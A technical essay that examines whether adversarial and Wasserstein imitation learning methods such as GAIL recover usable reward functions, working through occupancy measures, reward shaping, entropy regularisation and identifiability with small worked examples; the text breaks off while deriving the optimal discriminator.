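# Whether adversarial and Wasserstein imitation learning recover a usable reward function

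## Learning from demonstrations, and what a usable reward would be

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an agent that already does it well, called the expert, such as a driver, a pilot or a trained robot. Adversarial imitation learning is one family of methods that train two models against each other. A critic learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for behaviour that the critic scores as expert-like. Training produces the learner, which is what most users want, and a trained critic as a by-product.

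The critic supplies the reward throughout training, and people might want to keep using it afterwards. An engineer might want to train a second robot with it, or retrain the first after a motor has worn. A researcher might want to learn from it what the expert was trying to achieve. A critic can work for one of these uses and fail for another.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) give the probability that the next state is s′. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each step. The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the reward is known, reinforcement learning searches for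 a policy with the highest expected return.

We will use one toy example throughout. A small robot is either off its charging pad (state A) or on it (state B), and it has two buttons: "stay" keeps it in its current state, and "switch" moves it to the other. The true reward is 1 for each step that begins on the pad and 0 otherwise, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot starts in A. The best policy presses "switch" once and then "stay" at every later step, for a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

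The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted:

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. For the robot's best policy, μ is 0.1 on "switch in A", 0.9 on "stay in B" and zero elsewhere. The expected return is the sum of μ(s,a)·r(s,a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ, which here gives 0.9/0.1 = 9 again. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward, even an unknown one, which is why many imitation methods try to match the expert's occupancy measure.

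### Copying actions, inferring rewards, fooling a critic

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. It needs no reward and no further interaction with the environment. Its errors can compound, because one wrong action may lead to a state that the expert never visited and that the recordings don't cover. It also relies on the dynamics staying the same as when the expert acted. Suppose someone rewires the pad robot so that "stay" moves it and "switch" leaves it in place. A clone of the expert would choose "switch" in A, remain there, and never collect any reward. A robot that knew the reward could practise under the new wiring and get back to a return of 9.

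Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains the demonstrated behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the field its first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* repeats that line to explain why anyone would take the extra step of inferring a reward. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise argues that a reward stays useful when the new agent or its environment differs mildly from the original, whereas even a slight change in the noise of the dynamics can undermine a policy.

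Most algorithms for the inverse problem alternate between two steps, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives a version that first finds the best policy under its current guess at the reward. It then raises the reward for whatever the expert does more often than that policy and lowers it for whatever the expert does less often. The first step takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem for every guess.

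Adversarial imitation interleaves the two. In the usual classifier version, the critic is a discriminator D(s,a), a number between 0 and 1 that training pushes towards 1 on the expert's pairs and towards 0 on the learner's. (Some papers use the opposite labels.) *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) gives its objective as the maximum over D of

E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s,a))].

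*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a training loop in which the learner first acts and records its state-action pairs. The discriminator then trains on these pairs and the expert's. Each of the learner's pairs receives a surrogate reward, which is some function of the discriminator's log-odds log(D/(1 − D)), and a few steps of reinforcement learning update the policy to increase that reward. Because the learner has changed, the next round produces a different reward. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is the best-known method of this kind. Wasserstein methods replace the discriminator with a function that measures a distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures.

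Abbeel and Ng pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that their learner can perform about as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the kerb. A learner that matches the expert's average discounted features then earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are.

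A learned reward is also not automatically more portable than a clone. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared cloning with reward learning on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method was given 100 expert trajectories. The reward-learning methods then trained a new policy for each test environment, while the clone's policy stayed fixed. The score was the worst loss of true return, including the entropy bonus, over 1,000 unseen dynamics. With one family of training environments, the clone lost 0.15, a reward inferred from a single environment lost 0.18, and GAIL's reward lost 0.27. With a more uneven family, the losses were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.96. A reward inferred from demonstrations under several well-chosen dynamics did beat the clone, losing 0.03 and 0.13. These environments are tiny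 and tabular, but they show that Ng and Russell's slogan, which holds for the true reward, need not hold for the reward an algorithm returns.

### The constant reward, and why randomness helps

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as the central difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest example is a reward equal to the same constant c everywhere. Every policy then has the return c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A constant reward is therefore a formally correct solution to every inverse reinforcement learning problem, but it is useless for training. Ng and Russell's heuristic was to prefer, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible.

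Later work mostly changes the model of the expert instead. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning the agent maximises

E Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) + λH(π(·|sₜ)) ],

where H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the choice in state s, a measure of how random it is, and the entropy weight λ sets how much randomness is worth. Setting λ = 0 brings back the ordinary problem.

To see what λ > 0 does, take a single choice among actions with values xₐ. The probabilities qₐ that maximise Σ qₐxₐ + λH(q) are proportional to exp(xₐ/λ), and the value they achieve is λ log Σ exp(xₐ/λ), a smoothed version of the maximum. The objective is strictly concave, so there is only one such set of probabilities. Applying this in every state gives three equations:

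Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Q is the value of taking action a now and acting well afterwards, and V is the value of the state. The policy in the last line is the soft-optimal policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves for λ = 1 that the equations have exactly one solution, because applying the first two lines to any two candidates for Q leaves them at most γ times as far apart as before, so repeated updates converge to the same Q from any starting point.

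In the pad robot example, both states offer the same two destinations, so V(B) − V(A) equals the difference in reward, which is 1. Heading for the pad is therefore worth γ × 1 = 0.9 more than heading off it. The soft-optimal robot chooses the pad with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9/λ)), which is 71% at λ = 1 and 99.99% at λ = 0.1.

Under a constant reward the soft-optimal policy is uniformly random, so a constant reward now explains only an expert who picks actions uniformly at random. How often the expert chooses each action now also gives information about the size of the reward. At λ = 0 the robot always goes to the pad, whether the pad is worth 1 or 0.001. At λ = 1, an observer who sees it choose the pad 71% of the time can use the log-odds to infer a reward gap of 1 between the two states, provided the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state. The observer must also know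 λ, because doubling both the reward and λ doesn't change the policy.

Gleave and Toyer defend the entropy bonus as a model of human error in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible, so a few slips in the recordings do not rule out every sensible reward. Kang proves that this model predicts the same data as a long-established one from econometrics, in which people maximise exactly but each option carries a private random shock that the observer cannot see. The match holds when the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution. These arguments support the assumption that experts are soft-optimal, but they do not guarantee that a given driver or surgeon is.

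### Shaping

Entropy rules out the constant reward as a solution for every set of demonstrations, but a larger ambiguity remains, which people first encountered as a practical problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

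Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states before a goal, with a reward of −1 per step. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, an agent that steps forward and then back gains 2 − 1 = 1, and it can repeat this loop to collect unlimited reward. The fix is to assign a number Φ(s) to each state and make the bonus for each step equal to the change in Φ. With Φ = 0, 3, 6, 9 along the row, a step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without a bonus.

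In general, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any bounded shaping function Φ. In the discounted return of an infinite trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, such as +γΦ(s₁) and −γΦ(s₁), leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Shaping does not change the entropy term, so soft-optimal policies also stay the same. Q and V both fall by Φ(s), and the policy depends only on Q − V.

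Ng, Harada and Russell published the theorem and a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). By the converse, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number may alter the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the converse by showing that shaping is the only addition guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy even given certain kinds of partial knowledge of the dynamics.

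This is reassuring for an engineer designing a reward but bad news for someone trying to recover one, who cannot tell the true reward from any shaped version of it by looking at the expert's behaviour. Shaping also has a catch that matters a good deal for transfer. Take the pad robot at λ = 0 and let Φ be the best achievable return from each state, 9 in A and 10 in B. The shaped reward is then −0.9 for any step that ends off the pad and 0 for any step that ends on it. It is sound under any wiring when written this way, in terms of where the step ends.

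Many learned rewards, however, take only the state and the action as inputs. The same shaped reward must then be 0 for "switch in A" and "stay in B", and −0.9 for "stay in A" and "switch in B". These values depend on the old wiring. None is above zero, so the best policy under any dynamics is to keep taking the two actions worth 0. Those are the expert's old actions, so optimising this reward gives the same policy as behavioural cloning, which stays in A forever after the rewiring.

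### Four grades of usable

"Usable" can therefore mean at least four things.

1. The reward guides the policy during imitation. It may change from round to round, so long as the learner ends up close to the expert.
2. Frozen, it trains a fresh policy from scratch in the same environment, and that policy does well by the true reward.
3. It trains a good policy under changed dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact: a reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, its optimal policy falls short of the best by at most ε, measured by the true reward.
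4. It equals the true reward up to a constant. This is what an economist needs who wants to learn from doctors' decisions how they trade risk against benefit.

Grade 3 depends on the set of dynamics considered, which should include the original dynamics. Each grade then implies the ones before it. Adding a constant c to the reward changes every policy's return by c/(1 − γ) under any dynamics, so a grade 4 reward transfers to all of them. This assumes that episodes do not end early. If they can, a policy that lasts longer collects more of the constant, so Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length episodes when comparing algorithms. A grade 3 reward can also be used for retraining in the original environment, because the set includes it. A fixed reward that can train a new policy can, in principle, also guide a half-trained one.

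None of these implications runs backwards. Here are four rewards for the pad robot at λ = 0.

| Reward | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Twice the true reward | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3, under any dynamics |
| Shaped, with the old wiring built in | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 2, and 3 for mild changes |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, as the last of a series |

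The constant is included because successful adversarial training ends with one. The discriminator's log-odds approximate the logarithm of the expert's occupancy measure divided by the learner's. Once the two measures match, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0 for every state-action pair they visit. The sequence of discriminators may have trained the learner to match the expert exactly, but the final discriminator gives a new learner no signal to learn from.

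A recovered reward can work for retraining in the original environment and still have the wrong sign for transfer to a new one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a two-state environment in which the next state has the same probability distribution whatever the agent does. The expert's reward is 1 in one of the states, but since actions have no effect, a soft-optimal expert acts at random. The negative of the true reward leads to the same random behaviour, so it also solves the inverse problem exactly. If the agent is then given some control over the next state, the negated reward drives it away from the state that the expert valued.

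*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if a method cannot tell a reward from its shaped versions, the reward it recovers may fail under a different discount factor, even if the dynamics stay the same. A shaping term built with γ₁ equals the one built with γ₂, which leaves the optimal policy under γ₂ unchanged, plus a remainder, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). If Φ is large enough, that remainder can outweigh the true reward.

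Transfer and full recovery differ less here. If the robot's buttons do the opposite of what they should less than half the time, the expert's old button choices are still the right ones. The shaped reward in the table therefore still trains the best policy, even though it differs from the true reward by more than a constant. Villin and colleagues tested sets of dynamics in which every member leaves the same part of the reward undetermined. Rewards transferred perfectly within such a set, and the imitation methods stayed competitive with reward learning.

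With λ > 0 and a richer set of changes to the dynamics, that room for error in the reward disappears. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their own earlier result that exact transfer to any full-dimensional set of dynamics, one that contains every small variation around some starting point, is possible if and only if the expert's behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant. A soft-optimal policy shifts a little with every small change in the dynamics, so any other error in the reward will produce the wrong policy under some variation. Even doubling the reward changes the policy. At λ = 1, a robot given twice the true reward heads for the pad 86% of the time, compared with 71% for the expert.

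## How constraints in the objective determine the reward

A reward that works under every small change in the dynamics must equal the true reward up to a constant. Whether an imitation method can find such a reward depends first on its objective, even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) derived the objective behind adversarial imitation from a constrained optimisation problem. The reward in that problem is a set of Lagrange multipliers, the weights that an optimiser places on the constraints.

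The word "constraint" has three meanings in this literature. A matching constraint requires the learner to behave like the expert. A reward-class constraint limits which functions can serve as the reward. A behavioural constraint, such as a safety rule, limits what the expert could do during the demonstrations.

A problem even smaller than the pad robot shows how each of these affects the learned reward. It has one state and two actions, a₁ and a₂, and the expert takes a₁ 80% of the time. Since the state never changes, the expert's occupancy measure is its policy, μ_E = (0.8, 0.2). Adding a constant to both rewards never changes behaviour, so a method can learn at most the reward gap r(a₁) − r(a₂).

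### Rewards as the price of matching

The derivation starts by replacing policies with occupancy measures. A table of non-negative numbers μ(s,a) is the occupancy measure of some policy if the visits to each state equal the visits that flow into it:

Σₐ μ(s,a) = (1 − γ)ν₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) μ(s′,a′),

where ν₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the second sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). Let M be the set of tables that satisfy these flow equations. Each table in M gives back its policy through π(a|s) = μ(s,a)/Σₐ′ μ(s,a′), so a search over policies can become a search over M. The search is easier there because M is convex (the average of two members is also a member) and the return is linear in μ.

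A policy's entropy can also be written as a function of μ, H(μ) = −Σ μ(s,a) log π(a|s). Ho and Ermon prove that H is strictly concave, so the entropy of the average of two different occupancy measures is greater than the average of their entropies.

Now take the problem of maximising λH(μ) over M, subject to μ(s,a) = μ_E(s,a) for every pair. As a way of finding a policy this looks pointless, because only μ_E satisfies the equalities. The interest lies in the multipliers. Attach a number r(s,a) to each equality and move the equalities into the objective:

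L(μ,r) = λH(μ) + Σ r(s,a) [μ(s,a) − μ_E(s,a)].

For a fixed r, the terms containing μ_E are constants. Maximising L over μ therefore means maximising return under r plus λ times entropy, which is ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with r as the reward. The dual problem then chooses r to make this maximum as small as possible:

min over r of { max over μ in M of [λH(μ) + r·μ] − r·μ_E },

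where r·μ is short for Σ r(s,a)μ(s,a). Apart from the expert's own entropy, which does not depend on r, the quantity in braces is the margin by which the best policy beats the expert under r. The dual problem thus looks for a reward under which the expert is as close to optimal as possible. This is maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Gleave and Toyer's primer derives.

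M is convex and H is concave, so the two problems have the same optimal value. Because H is strictly concave, only one μ maximises L at the optimal r, and that μ must be μ_E. Reinforcement learning on the learned reward with the same λ therefore recovers the expert's behaviour exactly. Ho and Ermon give the argument for λ = 1, and it holds for any λ > 0.

They also show that the older algorithms, which solve a full reinforcement learning problem for every guess at the reward, perform dual ascent, adjusting every multiplier by the remaining mismatch μ_E − μ with each new guess. In the one-state example with λ = 1, both rewards start at zero, so the learner takes each action half the time. The mismatch is 0.3 on a₁ and −0.3 on a₂, and a full step raises the reward gap to 0.6. The learner now takes a₁ 65% of the time. The next two steps raise the gap to 0.91 and then 1.08, and it keeps rising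 until the learner reaches 80%. Each multiplier is the running total of past mismatches, so it keeps its value after the mismatch has gone.

### The numbers that stay free

The equalities fix μ, but many different r can serve as the multipliers. To find them all, attach a second set of multipliers v(s) to the flow equations, one per state, and set the derivative of the objective with respect to μ(s,a) to zero. The derivative of H is −log π(a|s), so at μ_E the condition becomes

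r(s,a) = λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s,a].

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this formula gives exactly the rewards that explain the expert. Their theorem assumes that the expert's policy is known and gives every action in every state a positive probability. For any choice of v, the expert's policy is soft-optimal for the resulting r, and v is the value function. Every reward that explains the expert has this form, because the equations for a soft-optimal policy rearrange into the formula with v equal to the reward's value function V.

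The proof that every v works is short. Let V be the actual value function under r, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Putting the formula for r into the equation for V gives

exp g(s) = Σₐ π_E(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)|s,a]).

The right-hand side is a weighted average. In the state where g takes its smallest value m, that average is at least exp(γm), so m ≥ γm, which requires m ≥ 0. The same reasoning shows that the largest value of g is at most 0, so g is zero everywhere and V = v.

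Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A reward has |S|·|A| entries, one for each state-action pair. A policy has only |S|·(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining |S| free numbers are the values v(s). They enter the reward as shaping with Φ = −v, so entropy and exact matching together identify the reward up to shaping. Kang credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with proving the same result in 2002 for discrete choice models.

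For the pad robot at λ = 1, the true reward and r = log π_E both explain the demonstrations perfectly. Setting v(A) = 12.41 and v(B) = 13.41 gives the true reward. Setting v = 0 gives log π_E, which is −0.34 for heading to the pad and −1.24 for heading off it.

We can always choose v = 0, which gives the reward λ log π_E. Under any dynamics, this reward makes the value function zero in every state, because the expert's action probabilities add up to 1, and the soft-optimal policy is therefore π_E. Like the shaped reward with the old wiring built in, it only reproduces the expert's old button choices.

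With one state, v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is the constant (1 − γ)v, so shaping cannot affect the reward gap between the two actions. That gap is λ log(0.8/0.2) = λ log 4, or about 1.386 at λ = 1. Exact matching with a known λ therefore recovers the reward up to a constant in this case. With several states, recovering it to that extent generally requires more information, such as demonstrations by several experts under different dynamics.

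### What happens without entropy

At λ = 0, the dual problem for the one-state example is to minimise max(r(a₁), r(a₂)) − 0.8r(a₁) − 0.2r(a₂). If the gap g = r(a₁) − r(a₂) is positive, this equals 0.2g, the expected reward lost by taking the worse action a₂ 20% of the time. If g is negative, it equals 0.8|g|. The minimum is therefore at g = 0. A reward maximiser who uses both actions must be indifferent between them, so only constant rewards fit.

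Entropy changes this by giving the expert another reason to mix. The function to minimise becomes λ log(1 + exp(g/λ)) − 0.8g, which has its minimum at g = λ log 4. The gap g therefore shrinks towards zero as λ does.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula that covers this case. Without any regulariser, the rewards that explain an expert are

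r(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s,a] − e(s,a),

where e(s,a) is zero on the pairs that the expert visits and any non-negative number elsewhere. Setting v and e to zero gives the zero reward, so constant rewards are always among the solutions. If the expert visits every pair, e disappears and only shaping is left. The solution set is then the same for every such expert. One who takes a₁ 80% of the time and one who takes it 20% of the time both lead to a gap of 0.

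An observer learns slightly more from an expert who always takes a₁. The gap can then be zero or any positive number, so the observer learns that a₁ is at least as good as a₂ but not how much better it is.

In their adversarial imitation experiments, Ho and Ermon used no entropy term on eight of nine control tasks. On the ninth, a simulated reaching arm, they set the entropy weight λ to 0.001, which improved the learned policy when they had four demonstrations. In the one-state example, that λ would produce a reward gap of 0.0014. A tiny λ does little harm to imitation, but it leaves a correspondingly weak reward at the end of training.

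### From equalities to a penalty

Exact matching is impractical in large environments. A finite set of recordings doesn't contain most state-action pairs, so the estimated μ_E is zero for those pairs, and a learner that satisfied the equalities could never visit them. Large environments also need many equalities, one for each pair. Ho and Ermon therefore replace the equalities with a penalty on the mismatch.

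They construct the penalty from a convex function ψ(r) that makes some rewards more expensive than others. Its convex conjugate is

ψ*(d) = max over r of [r·d − ψ(r)].

With d = μ_E − μ, the product r·d is how much more reward the expert gets than the learner under r, and ψ*(d) is the largest value of r·d − ψ(r) over all rewards r. The learner then maximises λH(μ) − ψ*(μ_E − μ). Ho and Ermon use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so their ψ* takes μ − μ_E.

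| Cost of a reward, ψ(r) | Resulting penalty on the mismatch, ψ*(d) |
|---|---|
| Zero for every reward | Zero if d = 0 and infinite otherwise, which is exact matching |
| Zero inside a reward class, infinite outside it | The largest value of r·d within the class |
| (α/2) Σ r(s,a)² | Σ d(s,a)²/(2α) |

The table also shows that matching constraints and reward-class constraints are closely linked. If the method may use any reward, the learner must match the expert exactly, because even the smallest mismatch will change the score under some reward. If the method restricts or penalizes the choice of reward, some mismatches carry no penalty. GAIL uses another choice of ψ, which makes the penalty for mismatch equal to the best score a classifier can achieve at distinguishing the learner from the expert.

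Policy and reward now meet at a saddle point of

L(μ,r) = λH(μ) + r·(μ − μ_E) + ψ(r).

The learner chooses μ to maximise L, and the critic chooses r to minimise it. Since L is concave in μ and convex in r, and M is convex, closed and bounded, the order of the two choices does not affect the value. At the saddle point neither side can improve alone, so the learner's policy is optimal for the final reward, and uniquely so because λH is strictly concave. This gives Ho and Ermon's central result that inverse reinforcement learning with cost ψ, followed by reinforcement learning on its output, produces the same policy as minimising ψ*(μ_E − μ) − λH(μ) directly.

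At an exact saddle point with λ > 0, the frozen reward can therefore train a new policy in the same environment to do as well as the first learner. But this reward makes the learner's policy soft-optimal, and that policy may differ from the expert's.

With the squared cost in the last row of the table, the critic's best reward is r = (μ_E − μ)/α, which is proportional to the remaining mismatch. Entropy pulls the learner's frequency of a₁ towards 50%, the reward pulls it towards 80%, and it settles in between. At λ = 1 and α = 1, the learner takes a₁ 60% of the time and the reward gap is 0.40. Lowering α to 0.1 raises these to 75% and 1.08, and lowering it to 0.01 raises them to 79% and 1.34. In each case, the learner's policy is soft-optimal for the gap, which is smaller than the expert's 1.386.

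When λ is 0, nothing keeps the learner from matching the expert exactly, so the mismatch and the reward are both zero. The constant critic at the end of successful adversarial training is an example. A penalty of this kind produces a non-zero final reward only if something, here the entropy bonus, prevents a perfect match.

The cost ψ also determines parts of the reward that the demonstrations leave open. The squared cost always yields r(a₁) = −r(a₂), because adding a constant to such a reward would increase ψ without helping the reward distinguish the expert from the learner. Kang examines the same effect in IQ-Learn, which learns action values Q and computes a reward from them. Adding any function of the state to Q changes only the term of IQ-Learn's objective that contains ψ, so that term alone determines which shaped version of the reward IQ-Learn returns. Kang describes this as a preference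 of the penalty rather than identification of the true reward. A unique reward from such an algorithm is therefore not evidence that the expert's behaviour determined it.

### Limits on the reward class

Suppose that both rewards in the one-state example must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the gap between them is at most 1. At λ = 1 the method chooses this maximum gap, and the learner takes a₁ only 73% of the time. If the bounds are −0.7 and 0.7, a gap of 1.386 is allowed, and the learner matches the expert exactly. If the reward can depend only on the state, the gap is zero and the learner takes a₁ 50% of the time.

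The policy depends on the scale of the rewards in the class relative to the entropy weight λ. Ho and Ermon note that multiplying every reward in a class by a constant has the same effect on the policy as dividing λ by that constant. With λ = 0.5, the gap needed for matching falls to 0.69, so the tighter bounds suffice.

The choice of reward class also determines which features of behaviour the learner tries to match. If rewards are weighted sums of features and the squares of the weights add up to at most 1, the penalty is the Euclidean distance between the expert's and learner's average features. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning uses this objective. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 instead, the penalty is the largest difference in any single feature's average. If the rewards are functions with limited steepness, the penalty is a Wasserstein distance.

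A learner can imitate the expert poorly if its class of reward functions omits the true reward. Ho and Ermon found an extreme case when they compared GAIL with two methods that use fixed linear classes. The linear methods mostly came near the expert on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, but on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, their policies consistently did worse than choosing actions uniformly at random.

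Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for tasks of fixed length with λ > 0 and unlimited data, the min–max objective amounts to maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies that the reward class can produce. When no reward in the class explains the expert, the method therefore learns the one whose policy generates trajectories closest to the expert's in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. In the example with bounds of ±0.5, the closest any available reward can come to 80% is 73%.

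Their equivalence also holds in the other direction. If the class consists of functions λ log p(a|s), one for each policy p in some set, then inverse reinforcement learning over that class is the same as behavioural cloning over that set of policies, even with a finite number of recordings. This is the v = 0 reward again, so a method can complete the min–max procedure and still return a cloned policy written as a reward.

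Narrowing the reward class can also help, because it can exclude the shaped versions of the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They show that entropy-regularised matching identifies the reward exactly if the true reward is in the class and no non-zero combination of the features is itself a shaping term. When the dynamics are known, an engineer can check the second condition by computing the rank of a matrix. In the one-state example, the expert's behaviour fixes the gap between r(a₁) and r(a₂) at 1.386, so if we assume that a₂ is worth 0, r(a₁) must be 1.386.

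A bounded class is useful for statistical reasons too. With d features of size at most R and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the same paper shows that about

32R² log(2d/δ)/ε²

expert trajectories of sufficient length are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, for the learner to come within ε of the expert under the true reward. For ten features of size at most 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 19,000 trajectories. Ten times as many features would require fewer than 40% more. This guarantee concerns the learner's performance and allows the learned reward to be wrong.

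The 2026 paper bounds the error in the reward weights themselves. For linear rewards, the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, but the paper measures that error by its effect on behaviour. If changing the weights in some direction leaves the soft-optimal trajectories the same, the loss is flat in that direction, and no number of trajectories will determine the weights along it.

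### Rules that bind the expert

The arguments so far assume that the expert was free to choose any policy, but many experts are constrained. For example, a driver may stay at exactly 100 km/h because that is the legal limit, and recordings of this driver would not show whether they would have preferred 105 or 150.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study experts who maximise reward plus entropy while keeping the average discounted total of some quantity, such as time spent in a dangerous area, within a limit that the observer knows. Their example also has one state and two actions. The true rewards are 0 and 2, the entropy weight is 1, and a rule limits the second action to 75% of choices. Without the rule, the expert would take the second action 88% of the time, so the rule holds it to exactly 75%.

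An observer who ignores the rule computes a gap of log 3, about 1.10, when the true gap is 2. An observer who accounts for the rule can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10, because the limit may have kept the expert from choosing a₁ more often. Likewise, if a rule had limited a₁ to 80% in the 80/20 example, any gap of 1.386 or more would fit the expert's behavior.

Their general formula for the rewards that explain an expert is

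r(s,a) = f′(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s,a] + Σᵢ ξᵢkᵢ(s,a) − e(s,a).

Here f is the regulariser that the expert is assumed to minimise while maximising reward, and f′(s,a) is its derivative at μ_E. For entropy, f = −λH and f′ = λ log π_E. Each kᵢ is the cost function of a constraint whose limit the expert has reached, and each multiplier ξᵢ can be any non-negative number. As before, e is non-negative, and is zero for every state-action pair the expert visits. Each constraint whose limit the expert has reached therefore adds a direction, beyond shaping, in which the reward can vary, while constraints whose limits it has not reached add none.

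Ignoring the constraints is harmless as long as they stay in force. With a strictly convex regulariser, a constrained expert behaves like an unconstrained one whose reward is r − Σᵢ ξᵢkᵢ for the right multipliers. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can find that reward if its reward class contains it, and a learner trained on it will copy the expert. But the learner stops matching the expert once the constraint is lifted. In the example, a learner with the reward gap of 1.10 continues to take the second action 75% of the time, while the expert would move to 88%.

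The same formula shows that identification up to shaping depends on entropy in particular. If the example uses half the sum of squared probabilities, f(μ) = ½Σ μ(a)², instead of entropy, and the rule is removed, the expert takes the better action every time for any reward gap of 1 or more, because the probability of the other action cannot fall below zero. The term e(s,a) then returns, and the observer can no longer tell a gap of 2 from a gap of 50.

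Entropy avoids this because its derivative grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so every action keeps a positive probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that any differentiable regulariser with this property identifies the reward up to shaping when no safety limit is active. Sparse Tsallis entropy lacks this property, so it lets policies drop poor actions altogether.

Even when no probability reaches zero, the size of the recovered reward depends on the regulariser the observer assumes. For the expert who takes a₁ 80% of the time, entropy with λ = 1 implies a reward gap of 1.386, while the squared regulariser implies a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

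## The GAIL discriminator as a reward

Ho and Ermon designed GAIL, the classifier version of adversarial imitation, to produce policies. On their harder simulated robots, those policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. The trained classifier usually provides only a weak reward signal. Most later authors call it useless as a reward because it ends up giving everything the same score, but the scores become exactly equal only under conditions that GAIL's own objective often violates.

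### The algorithm

In this section the discriminator D(s,a) scores the learner: it estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the expert, so a low D marks expert-like behaviour. Ho and Ermon use this convention. GAIL looks for a saddle point of

E_learner[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π).

Training maximises this objective over the discriminator and minimises it over the policy. In each round of the training loop, the discriminator takes a gradient step that increases the first two terms. The policy then takes a step that lowers the expected total cost, with log D(s,a) as the cost, minus λ times the policy's entropy. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation for the policy step, which limits how far the policy can move at once.

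The surrogate reward is therefore −log D, which is always positive. In the framework of the previous section, GAIL's penalty ψ(r) is the expert's average of r − log(1 − exp(−r)) for positive rewards, and infinite for any others. The expression being averaged is smallest at r = log 2, or about 0.69. Because ψ averages only over the expert's pairs, it does not penalize a positive reward on a pair that the expert never visits.

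### What the best discriminator computes

Hold the learner fixed. Each pair contributes μ log D + μ_E log(1 − D) to the objective, and a sufficiently flexible discriminator can choose D separately for each pair. Setting the derivative μ/D − μ_E/(1 − D) to zero gives

D*(s,a) = μ(s,a) / (μ(s,a) + μ_E(s,a)).

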